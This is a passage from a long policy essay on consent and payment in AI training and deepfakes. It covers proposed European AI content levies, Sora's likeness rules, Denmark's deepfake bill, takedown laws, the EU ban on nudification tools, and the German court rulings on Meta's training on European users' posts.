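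The French AI developer Mistral called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Open Future consulted Mistral and the image-model company Black Forest Labs while developing its scheme, but says the proposal is its own. A levy would let Mistral train on data without having to respect opt-outs, and its American competitors would also have to pay on their European sales. It might also spare Mistral the effects of a bill passed by the French Senate, under which courts would presume that a developer had used a protected work whenever some piece of evidence made this plausible. A percentage of revenue is much easier to budget for than an unknown number of lawsuits. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, opposes the bill and prefers a tax, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), an AI-written news summary.

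Governments have begun to consider payment, though not necessarily in this form. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported a joint appeal in November for new legislation. By 3 December, thirteen countries supported a German-led call to make AI companies pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). Mills's *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (2026) describes Germany's own plan, which would charge for AI output that competes directly with human work. Copyright owners who allowed unrestricted training would receive collective royalties, and those who opted out would negotiate for themselves.

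### Sixty years of charging for private copies

Governments have long charged for copying that nobody could license one copy at a time. When people began taping music at home, record companies could not monitor them, so Germany introduced a levy on recording equipment in 1965. Many other European countries did the same, and the levy is now often part of the price of a phone or a hard drive. The buyer can copy music and films for personal use, and a collecting society receives the money. In France, the levy has raised more than 200 million euros in a typical recent year.

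Nobody records what each buyer copies, so the societies estimate it from surveys, sales and broadcasts, assuming that people mostly copy what is popular. Under French law, authors receive half of the money for music, and performers and producers receive a quarter each. For films, each group receives a third. The societies must also spend a quarter of the total on cultural purposes, such as live performances and training for artists. In a 2013 case between Amazon and the Austrian society Austro-Mechana, the EU's Court of Justice accepted a rule that sent half the money to social and cultural institutions, as long as those institutions actually benefited the rightholders and did not discriminate among them. A stewards' share for libraries would stretch that principle, because a library benefits the public at least as much as it benefits authors.

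Distribution has gone wrong even when the societies knew whom to pay. For decades VG Wort, the German society for writers, passed up to half of the authors' levy income to their publishers. Martin Vogel, one of its own authors, had to sue to establish that it had no right to do this. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2016, and VG Wort had to reclaim several years of payments. An heir who had never heard of VG Wort could hardly have noticed the mistake.

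An AI levy would be harder to distribute. A record has the performer's name on it and a radio station can supply a playlist, but a forum post may have only a pseudonym. *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, says that checking the identities and bank details of the owners of billions of data points will be "practically impossible". It also cites an Indian labour welfare fund in which 52 billion rupees had piled up without reaching workers. Copyright societies differ from welfare funds, but money could pile up in the same way at any body that finds it easier to collect than to pay out.

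### Dividing 100 million euros

Suppose an AI levy raises 100 million euros, and the training data consists of novels, news articles, recipes and forum posts. The owners have registered every novel, article and recipe, but nobody has registered a forum post. The fund could pay the same amount for each registered work, or it could pay everyone according to use, estimated here by word count in the training data.

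| | Works | Words in each | Payment per work, equal shares | Payment per work, by words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 50,000 | 100,000 | €100 | €1,000 |
| News articles | 350,000 | 1,000 | €100 | €10 |
| Recipes | 600,000 | 250 | €100 | €2.50 |
| Forum posts | 90 million | 50 | nothing | €0.50 |

If the fund divides its 100 million euros equally among one million registered works, each work earns 100 euros. The recipe publishers collect 60 million euros and the novelists 5 million. A novelist who registered each of her book's twenty chapters separately would earn about 2,000 euros instead of 100. Publishers with large catalogues of short works would do best, and the forum's members would get nothing.

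The data contains 10 billion words, so paying by the word comes to one cent per word. The novelists' total rises to 50 million euros and the recipe publishers' falls to 1.5 million. The forum's members are now nominally due 45 million. Each search for a member costs 30 euros, so the fund would not look for the writer of a single post, but a member who had written 1,000 posts would be owed 500 euros. The fund could therefore start with the most active members, if the forum was willing to identify them.

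If the fund returned all 45 million unclaimed euros to the registered owners, the payment for each novel would rise from 1,000 to about 1,818 euros, and the novelists' organisation would have a financial reason not to look hard for the forum's members. If the money went to libraries and open knowledge projects, no registered owner would profit from a failed search, and the forum's members might at least use what it paid for. This seems to be the best argument for a stewards' share, although stewards who received the unclaimed money would also gain from failed searches. A share fixed in advance, as Open Future proposes, avoids that problem.

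Word count is only a rough measure of use. A short proof may teach a model more than a long novel, and DPIIT notes that training weights its sources in subtle and non-linear ways, which makes it very hard to measure what one work contributed to an answer. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation doubts that any rule for dividing the money would work well. It expects equal shares to be too small to encourage anyone to write, and shares based on a work's value to be subjective and probably unfair. India's proposal leaves the choice of rule to the organisations that represent each class of works.

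### Losing the right to refuse

About half of the Spanish writers who answered the 2025 survey would have refused to take part in AI training even if paid, but a statutory licence would include them all. The strongest legal argument against including them relies on the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Under this test, a country may limit authors' rights only in certain special cases, and only if the limit does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

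Havlíková applies the test to AI training. A licence covering almost every work in existence may not count as a "special case", which a World Trade Organization panel has read as requiring a narrow scope. But private copying also affects an enormous number of works and has passed the same test, so she thinks the result depends on how precisely the law defines the permitted use. The condition on normal exploitation is easier to meet if the licence covers only the copying done in training, because one work in a vast data set earns so little that losing the chance to license it hardly affects its owner's market. The condition is harder to meet if the licence also covers the model's output, which can compete with the work.

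Fair payment counts in the licence's favour on the question of the author's legitimate interests. Havlíková cites the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben's view that even a broad exception may pass if the payment is adequate and authors can still opt out. India's licence and the European levy would both remove the opt-out, which she argues may be disproportionate whatever the payment. She also sees a dilemma for legislators, because a licence broad enough to protect developers whenever a model repeated its training text would probably fail the test, while one narrow enough to pass would leave them exposed.

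Both proposals do avoid one of Senftleben's own criticisms, that charging developers upfront would make them pay before they have anything to sell. Under either proposal, a developer would owe nothing until it earned money from its model.

The main reply to authors is that the right to refuse is worth less than it appears. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a blog post in favour of a levy, discusses GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that uses publishers' news archives only with their agreement. The publishers receive no money upfront and share half of the model's licence revenue. The post argues that this may be very little, because the model is unlikely to compete with larger ones. The right to refuse also doesn't let publishers demand payment from a developer that has no interest in a licence. Under a levy, they would give up that right but gain a claim on the revenue of every commercial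 model.

This bargain suits a publisher whose main concern is income, but it does nothing for a poet who objects to the technology, and she has reason to resent others accepting it for her. Open Future answers that owners could still control access by putting their work behind a paywall. But a paywall also shuts out human readers, and it doesn't help a novelist whose story someone else has pasted into a forum. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation warns that India's licence could push many owners to close off work that is now free to read.

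The untraceable author has less to lose from a statutory licence, since Article 4 already lets developers use her work without asking or paying. A licence would at least entitle her to payment, though in practice she would get nothing under India's, which would pay only those who register. The Centre suggests combining the licence with an opt-out, and expects fewer owners to opt out than under Article 4 because they would give up royalties by doing so. The poet could then refuse, while the untraceable author's work would stay in the scheme. If the fund kept her share for some years instead of dividing it among known owners, she could still collect it when she came forward.

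## Faces and voices: OpenAI's Sora, Denmark's deepfake bill and bans on nudification tools

Unlike a forum post, which may carry only a pseudonym, a photograph of a face shows a particular person. A film studio that wants to scan an actor knows whom to ask for permission to use their *likeness*, meaning their recognisable appearance or voice. The developer of a video tool does not know whom to ask, because its customers choose whom to put in a *deepfake*, a realistic image, video or recording that shows a person doing or saying something they never did.

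In 2021 an unknown Instagram account sent the Danish video game streamer Marie Watson one of her own holiday photographs, digitally altered to remove her clothes. "Suddenly, I was there naked," she recalled in Arab Times' *Denmark eyes new law to stop AI deepfakes* (2025). She learned of the fake only because the sender showed it to her. If it had gone to a private chat group instead, she might never have known about it and so could not have objected. Dead people can't object at all, so somebody else has to decide for them.

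### Sora's rules for the living, the dead and the fictional

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025. Its rules required living people to opt in before appearing in videos. To do so, a user recorded a short clip of their face and voice in the app, which OpenAI also used to verify their identity. They decided who could use their likeness: nobody else, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete a video or withdraw permission altogether. Withdrawal was practical because the app added an enrolled face when someone requested a video, so removing it did not require retraining the model.

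The "everyone" option was still very broad, but within a week OpenAI let people add written restrictions, such as a ban on putting them in political videos. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it got past the identity check within 24 hours by using deepfakes of well-known people.

OpenAI treated the dead and fictional characters quite differently:

| Who appears in the video | Rule at launch | Rule after October 2025 |
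|---|---|---|
| Living person | Forbidden unless they enrolled | The same, with stronger filters |
| Dead public figure | Allowed | Allowed until an authorised representative objects |
| Copyrighted character | Allowed unless the owner objected | OpenAI promised owners something closer to opt-in |

OpenAI first changed its rule for characters. Before the launch, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that film studios would have to opt out to keep their characters out of Sora videos, and that OpenAI would not accept a single objection covering a studio's whole catalogue. Within days of the launch, videos of famous cartoon characters filled the app. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the characters' owners would get more detailed control, similar to the opt-in for people's likenesses.

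Relatives of the dead had to complain in public. Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. Bernice King made the same request about her father, Martin Luther King Jr., whom users had shown in degrading scenes. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop generating videos of him while the company improved its safeguards. OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. From then on, authorised representatives could ask OpenAI to block the use of someone's likeness.

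That opt-out works only if somebody is there to use it. King's estate is easy to find and has lawyers. A singer who died in 1970 and left no traceable heirs has nobody to send the request, just as an orphan book has nobody to license it. An estate's permission is also weaker evidence of consent than the dead person's own would have been, because heirs may want the income or have different tastes.

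The opt-in rule for living people also failed to block some videos. The actor Bryan Cranston had not opted in, but his face and voice appeared in Sora videos during the first weeks. He took the problem to his union, SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October he and the union issued a joint statement with OpenAI and several talent agencies. In it, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its filters. The company announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the app and website shut on 26 April, less than seven months after the launch.

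### What actors won by contract

SAG-AFTRA, which represents American screen actors, had already negotiated consent rules with the Hollywood studios in the contract that ended its 118-day strike in November 2023. A studio that scanned an actor during a job needed the actor's consent to use the resulting digital replica, and had to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. It also had to pay the actor for the days they would otherwise have worked. If the studio built a recognisable replica from old footage, without the actor taking part, it still needed consent, but the contract set no minimum fee.

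An actor's consent continued after death unless the actor had limited it. If the actor had died without agreeing, the studio had to ask whoever represented their rights, or the union if nobody could identify or locate a representative. A missing heir therefore did not block the use forever, but the studio still needed the union's consent. The union is a plausible proxy because it knows what working actors tend to accept and has no claim to the heir's fee.

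The contract made exceptions for satire, criticism, docudrama and biographical works, and for edits that left a performance substantially as the actor gave it. It did not forbid studios from training models on performances. If a generated character drew on thousands of actors but resembled none of them, studios had to notify the union but did not need any individual actor's consent.

The video game agreement that SAG-AFTRA members ratified in 2025 also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, so a company can't use their voices to continue production without them.

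These terms bind only the companies that sign. OpenAI had not signed the studio contract, so Cranston had to rely on publicity and a joint statement. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, roughly one American in 2,000. Somebody like Marie Watson has no employer to strike against, and the terms would not apply to the person who made the fake, because that person was not producing a film.

### The Danish bill

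On 8 October 2026, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill that would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent. Someone had once turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. In B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), she also mentioned Karsten Hønge, a politician whose likeness had appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland.

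The bill follows a June 2025 cross-party agreement and an earlier version, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark sent to the European Commission for comment. The government may have changed some details since, but the draft and its notes give the fullest account of how the right is meant to work.

Denmark's draft bill covers an imitation only if people could confuse it with a genuine picture or recording of the person. A copy with neon green skin and pink eyes would probably be lawful, and so would a painted portrait, but discreet elf ears might not be enough. Imitating a distinctive voice can be enough by itself. The rule applies whether the maker used AI or ordinary editing software. A clear label lowers the risk of confusion and may take the imitation outside the rule. The ban covers only sharing with the general public, so a guest could still show a fake at a private party.

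The person shown holds the right, whether or not they are famous or Danish. Their consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, much as under the GDPR, and whoever publishes the imitation must prove they obtained it. The person can withdraw consent, but only for future publication. Under the draft, a breach can lead to compensation but not criminal punishment, and the victim doesn't have to show that the publisher meant harm.

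The draft also gives performers a separate right over imitations of their performances. Collective management organisations may license that right, because clearing each performance individually would be disproportionately difficult. The draft doesn't allow such licences for ordinary people's faces and voices, which its notes describe as too closely linked to personality. This distinction seems right, because no organisation knows whether a stranger would tolerate a fake of herself, whereas an actors' organisation may know what fee its members would expect for an imitated performance.

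Protection lasts for 50 years after the year of death, partly because imitations can offend survivors. Robin Williams died in 2014, so a realistic fake of him would need consent until the end of 2064. King died in 1968, so his protection would have ended at the end of 2018, seven years before Sora launched. For performers, the draft applies copyright's inheritance rules. The section on everyone else does not specify who could consent on a dead person's behalf, so a documentary maker would be unsure whom to ask.

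Caricature, satire, parody and criticism of people in power are exempt unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. This limit has caused much of the argument about free speech. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same limit in the October bill. The Danish think tank Justitia worried that Danish law does not clearly define misinformation, and a parliamentary committee raised this concern with the minister in Kulturudvalget's *Spørgsmål 29* (2025). A satirist who makes a realistic video of a minister announcing an absurd tax can't be sure how many viewers have to believe it before it stops being satire. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

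Whether the Danish proposal belongs in copyright law is also disputed. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) calls it "fundamentally flawed both conceptually and teleologically", meaning that copyright has the wrong concepts and purpose for the job. The European Commission also asked for changes, according to *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (Preiss, 2026), because the draft risked breaching EU rules, making platforms liable for more than they are now, and diverging from the AI Act.

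The bill's proposed starting date has slipped repeatedly. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm's summary, gives 31 March 2026, and the later draft gives 1 July. According to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), the bill still needed parliament's approval in October, and Stampe hoped it would take effect around New Year. Olson's *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026), a sponsored article of 7 December, already refers to a new regime, but that does not establish that parliament has passed the bill.

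### Searching for copies

A right to refuse is of little use to people who don't know a fake of them exists. Matching tools can help them find it, but they have to supply something to match.

StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, works from a particular image. Software on the person's phone or computer turns the image into a short digital fingerprint, and only the fingerprint goes to the participating platforms. For photographs, it uses a method called PDQ, which describes the pattern of light and dark as a string of 256 ones and zeros. Meta, which published the method, recommends treating two images as the same if their strings differ in at most 31 places. Shrinking a photograph or saving it at lower quality usually changes only a few places, so the platform can still recognise the copy.

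Watson could have used this method because the sender had given her the image. It would have caught copies of that fake on participating platforms. If the sender had made a second fake from another holiday photograph, the second fake would have had a different fingerprint and the search would have missed it. People who have never seen the fakes made of them can't use the method, because they have no image to fingerprint.

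Face matching can find a fake without a copy of it. In October 2025 YouTube began offering it to creators who earn money on the site. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube then lists videos in which the face seems to appear. The creator reviews the list and asks YouTube to remove any fakes. Some matches are genuine clips, because the software matches faces without checking whether the video is real.

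This kind of search also produces mistakes at scale. YouTube receives about 20 million videos a day. Suppose its software wrongly matched a given person with only one video in a million. That person would get

20,000,000 × 0.000001 = 20

false matches a day. If a million people enrolled, there would be 20 million false matches a day for somebody to look through. A stricter threshold would reduce the number but would miss more real fakes, especially those with poor lighting or a partly hidden face.

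Extending the service to everyone would also require a platform to hold face data on everyone who might appear in a fake. Clearview AI built such a collection without people's consent, and regulators have spent years trying to make it stop. Enrolment avoids this problem by searching only for people who agreed, but it leaves out everyone who has never heard of the tool.

### Removal after a complaint

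The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that it was published without the person's consent. The platform doesn't have to look for such images before it receives a request. The victim must therefore first find the image and work out how to complain, which in a case like Watson's could happen years after publication or never.

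The Act covers only intimate images, so it would not cover the fake video of Stampe speaking, but the Danish bill would. Denmark plans to rely on complaints too. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, but they must give a precise and sufficiently substantiated explanation of why it is illegal. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) describes the Danish proposal as a firmer legal basis for such complaints. A victim could cite one rule about realistic imitations instead of arguing that a video amounts to defamation or identity theft. The Danish Ministry of Culture acknowledged in the 2025 agreement that the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a video hidden from Danish users may stay visible abroad.

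In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 under the platform's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but after three weeks it had removed none of the others. The test was small, covered only one platform and predated the Take It Down Act, but it is a good argument for Denmark's choice of copyright law, despite the conceptual objections. Under American copyright law, platforms risk liability if they ignore a valid complaint, and in 2024 the nudity policy had no comparable legal backing. Copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, which often excludes the person pictured, but the Danish bill would give that person a claim of their own.

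Fast removal also leads platforms to remove things they should have left alone. Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined a sample drawn from 108 million copyright complaints, most of them sent to Google's search engine, and found in 2016 that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. About 4% targeted material that was not the work they claimed to protect. Automated systems sent most of these complaints, so a victim's signed request is probably more reliable. But the Take It Down Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and they risk a penalty if they leave up an illegal image, so a cautious company will delete whatever it is unsure about.

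Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned before the vote that people would use the Act against lawful speech. The Act gives people who post images no procedure for contesting a removal and sets no specific penalty for false complaints. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The European rules protect users somewhat better. Platforms must give reasons for a removal, let the user appeal, and suspend complaints from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones. A court can later decide whether a Danish video was satire, as Stampe intends, but the platform will decide first, and satire about current events may not be worth restoring six months later.

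### Banning the tools

Complaints work one image at a time, and software makes images much faster than people can report them. Over 11 days around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, created about 3 million sexualised images, by an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based on a sample of 20,000. That is roughly 190 a minute. At the same rate, about 545,000 more images would appear during a single 48-hour removal period. (Many showed people in underwear or swimwear and might not count as intimate images under the American law.)

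A ban on *nudification* tools doesn't require anyone to find an image or come forward as its victim. These tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude, as somebody did with Watson's. The European Parliament voted in June 2026 for an EU-wide ban on AI for sexualised deepfakes (Kammer, 2026, *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*). The ban is on the AI Act's list of prohibited practices and has applied since 2 December. Companies may not offer systems in the EU for making intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against this. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

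Under a ban on nudification tools, a regulator can test a tool with a volunteer's picture and act before anyone is harmed. If an app undresses the person in every photograph it receives, the regulator doesn't need to know whose photographs customers upload. Of these measures, only the ban can therefore protect someone who never learns of a fake.

In early December the ban had been in force for only a few days, too few to measure its effect. American lawsuits give some idea of what to expect. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had received a combined 200 million-plus visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California. In July the publication Indicator found 85 such sites still attracting a combined total of about 18.5 million visitors a month. Legal action can evidently close particular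 sites, but customers still had plenty of others. An EU-wide rule could do better, because app stores and hosting companies may drop a whole category of software more readily than block sites one by one.

The ban also restricts people who would consent. An adult model might want a fake nude of herself, but an app cannot reliably check that the person in an uploaded photograph is the customer. The simplest safeguard is to refuse every such request, which in practice comes close to a rule that nobody can consent to this use of their likeness. General image generators have a harder task, because a filter that blocks nudity may also block medical illustrations, life drawing and sex education. How much of this lawful material is lost will depend on which safeguards regulators accept as reasonable. For tools that only undress people, the loss to lawful users seems small, because nearly all use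 of these tools is likely to be abusive.

Software that people already have is much harder to regulate. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open image model and run it at home, where no company can add a filter. The AI Act's duties for users do not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, so only national criminal law covers a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate this way. Denmark already punishes the unjustified production of sexual material that manipulates a real person's appearance, with a fine or up to six months in prison. But the victim normally has to bring the case herself or ask the authorities to do so, which she cannot do until she finds out about the image.

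## Meta's use of European posts to train AI, and the people who appear in them

On 27 May 2025 Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, began training AI models on the public posts of its adult users in Europe. It told those users in advance and gave them a form for objecting. But their posts also show and name friends, children, colleagues and strangers. Many of these people have no account and received no notice, so they can't easily object.

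### Consent and legitimate interests

Under the GDPR a company needs a legal ground to process personal data, and only two are realistic for AI training on posts. One is consent, which is opt-in. The other is *legitimate interests*, which lets a company go ahead without asking if it passes a three-part test:

- The company has a lawful and specific interest, which may be purely commercial.
- The processing is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well.
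- The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the company's interest.

People can then object, and the company must stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue, so in practice the rule is opt-out.

Suppose a bride posts a public wedding album that shows a guest who has never used Facebook. If Meta needed the guest's consent, it would have to leave him out of its training data. Under the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis, it may use the picture after weighing his interests without consulting him. Meta would normally have to inform him, but the GDPR waives that duty when the data come from someone else and informing the person would take disproportionate effort.

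The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing such data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one. The main exceptions here are for explicit consent and for information that the person has "manifestly made public".

In December 2024 the EDPB adopted an opinion on how these rules apply to AI models. It accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interests for training, but only if it passes the test in each case. It said regulators should ask whether people could reasonably expect the use, given how public the data were, where they came from and what relationship the people had with the company. A developer that would otherwise fail the test may pass it by adding safeguards. The board also said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous,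 because somebody may be able to extract the data from it. The opinion set general criteria and did not approve Meta's plan.

### From the 2024 pause to training

Meta first told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the company's main European regulator, about its plan in March 2024. On 10 June it announced that training would start on 26 June. The DPC objected to parts of the plan, the privacy group noyb filed complaints, and Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, sent a warning letter. Meta paused the plan within days, and the DPC welcomed the decision in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for its opinion.

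On 14 April 2025, Meta announced a revised plan to train AI on public posts, comments, photos, videos and profile pictures from adults' accounts, going back to the day each account was opened. It said it would not use private messages. Meta would also train on people's conversations with its chatbot, and users could not object to that.

Meta notified users in its apps and by email, and they had about six weeks to object before training began. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta made after the regulator's recommendations, including longer notice, a simpler objection form, removal of some identifying details, and output filters. The DPC did not forbid the training, but it required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well these safeguards worked.

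The objection form was fairly easy to use. According to the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a user didn't have to give a reason, received a confirmation, and could cover several linked accounts with one objection. Confirmed objections from 2024 remained valid. Users could also keep posts out of the training data by making them private. An objection made after training affected only future models.

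### What the wedding guest could do

A user's objection doesn't cover photos of them or posts about them on other people's accounts. The Hamburg regulator advised asking the account holder to object or to delete the picture. A guest who appears in a bride's wedding album would therefore have to learn about the album, then persuade her to do one or the other. If the wedding hotel had posted the photo on its business page, it could only have taken the photo down, because Meta offered no way to object for the pages of businesses, schools and other institutions.

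Meta had a separate form for people without accounts, which covered data it had collected from the open internet or bought from other companies. This form required more details and supporting documents than the one for users, so a person worried about their data being in an AI model would have to give Meta more information about themselves.

Asking each account holder quickly becomes impractical. Suppose someone appears in public posts on five friends' accounts, and each friend has a 50% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that all five object is

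0.5^5 = 1/32 ≈ 3%.

The real figure would be higher because friends tend to think alike, but if even one friend ignores the email, the data can still be used for training.

Negotiation may be easy once the people involved can identify each other. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which people with different privacy preferences reached agreement in 97.5% of the scenarios they received, in just over three minutes. A bride and her guest could presumably do as well. But the participants already knew whom they had to negotiate with, while a passer-by in a holiday photograph doesn't know who took it.

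### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction on 12 May 2025, arguing that Meta hadn't shown the training to be necessary and that the safeguards would do little in practice. The court refused on 23 May, four days before training began.

In the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional customs. The consumer group had suggested using anonymised or synthetic data, or only conversations with the chatbot, but the court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. In weighing the interests, it noted that the posts were already public and that search engines could find them.

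The court held that users could reasonably expect AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the date given in Meta's first announcement. For older posts, it relied mainly on users' ability to object. Neither argument works for a wedding guest who appears in the bride's posts, because the guest posted nothing and can't use the bride's objection form. The court conceded that people in this position cannot prevent the use unless the account holder acts.

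The court still ruled for Meta because it considered the likely harm small. Meta had removed some identifying details, and a fact that appears only once in an enormous data set is unlikely to resurface in a model's answers. This reasoning is reasonable for a guest in one wedding album but less reassuring for a village teacher whose name appears in hundreds of parents' comments.

Sensitive data were harder to deal with. If a user publicly wishes a friend luck with chemotherapy, the post reveals health information that the friend hasn't made public. The Cologne court was certain that the training data would contain such information. It also acknowledged an earlier ruling against Meta by the EU's Court of Justice. Under that ruling, if a data set is collected as a whole and contains even one sensitive item, processing the set can be unlawful unless an exception applies.

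The court nevertheless found no breach. It drew on a 2019 case in which the Court of Justice decided that the ban applies to a search engine only after the affected person makes a request. Similarly, the friend would have to ask for the post's removal before Article 9 stopped Meta from using it. The court reasoned that reading the ban literally would make it impossible to train generative models on mass data in Europe, and that consent from everyone concerned can often hardly be obtained with reasonable effort.

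An opt-in rule became an opt-out rule because it was too hard to ask the people it protected for consent. The Illinois biometric law used against Clearview makes no exception for that difficulty.

The court ruled after an expedited review in which it could not refer questions to the Court of Justice and Meta had to show only that its version of the facts was more likely than not. heise online's *Urgent decision* reported that the ruling is final for the urgent proceedings but that the parties can still bring a full case. Regulators also had doubts. Hamburg's regulator had opened its own urgent proceedings to ban the training for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), though the training went ahead on schedule. Malta's regulator thought that using old social posts for AI might not be compatible with the purpose for which people had shared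 them (IDPC's *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*).

### A second court disagrees about non-users

In August 2025 another German court, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025), rejected an application for an injunction against the same training because it came too late. SOMI, a Dutch consumer foundation, had applied on 27 June, a month after the training began. It had known of the plan since April, and German courts usually expect an urgent application within about a month.

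The judges still commented on the substance, and thought Meta was very probably breaking Article 9 by processing sensitive data about people without accounts. They also thought no weighing of interests could justify this processing. Meta had argued that its model was extremely unlikely to output private individuals' data. The judges replied that if the model could output such data at all, the data must be in the model and in the training set.

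They also identified a weakness in the comparison with search engines. People can look up their own name in a search engine and ask for results to be removed, but nobody outside Meta can search the training set, so the friend with cancer can't know there is anything to ask Meta to remove. These remarks did not decide the case, but they are more convincing on this point than the Cologne ruling.

Later decisions have not settled the disagreement. The DPC decided one of noyb's 2024 complaints about the AI plan on 16 March 2026, and noyb lists the case as lost. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, had more success in a separate suit over Facebook's handling of his data. The court ordered Meta to keep sensitive data apart from other data, Marchandon reported for Reuters. It rejected Meta's arguments that the company did not collect such data intentionally and could not technically separate them. The Cologne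 court had given weight to similar arguments, though it distinguished AI training from the advertising at issue in earlier cases against Meta.

### What users knew and wanted

The best available figures come from noyb (2025), one of Meta's opponents, which paid the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Of these, 27% had not heard of the plan, and only 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data. Among Instagram users, 40% remembered the notice in the app, and among Facebook users, 39% remembered the email. Only 21% of respondents aged 16 to 30 remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60.

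People forget emails, so these figures probably understate how many notices arrived. Still, if most users don't remember being told, their failure to object is weak evidence of what they want.

noyb concluded that at least 68 million people in the EU never heard of the plan. It assumed that users elsewhere were about as well informed as Germans, who had a prominent court case in the news. The true number could well be higher. The 7% figure also needs care, because a person who doesn't want their data used may not mind enough to object. And the legal test asks what people could reasonably expect, not what they would like. The 73% who had heard of the plan help Meta on that question.

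Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who objected. Such a count would omit the wedding guest, as did noyb's survey, which covered only Meta's users.

### How one person's data reveal another

A photograph or a comment can identify someone directly. Data can also reveal information about people who don't appear in the data, because relatives, neighbours and friends resemble one another. If a woman publishes a genetic test showing a high risk of some disease, she also discloses something about her sister's risk.

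Suppose Anna and her sister Berta each have a score for some trait. Across the population the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between sisters is 0.8. A company that knows nothing about Anna does best by guessing 0, and its average squared error is 1. If it learns that Berta's score is *b*, its best guess for Anna is 0.8*b*, and its average squared error falls to

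1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

Berta's data remove 64% of the uncertainty about Anna, measured by variance. The typical error falls by less, from 1 to 0.6.

More people make the guess better. Suppose five friends each have a correlation of 0.8 with Anna, and resemble one another only to the extent that they all resemble her. The uncertainty about Anna is then

1 / (1 + 5 × 0.64/0.36) ≈ 0.10.

If one of the five withholds her data, it rises only to 0.12. Anna can protect only the remaining 0.10 herself. Each person's consent still looks divisible, but no single refusal gives Anna much privacy.

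Scholars of *group privacy* take this as a reason to treat privacy partly as a collective good. Kyi and colleagues cite Zong's argument that individual refusal doesn't change how companies collect data, while collective action might.

### Why data can be cheap even if people value privacy

*Too Much Data* (2022), by the economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three co-authors, models how this affects the price of data. In the model, a platform offers each user a price for her data. A user who sells loses privacy in proportion to how much the platform's uncertainty about her falls, and the platform gains from the same reduction.

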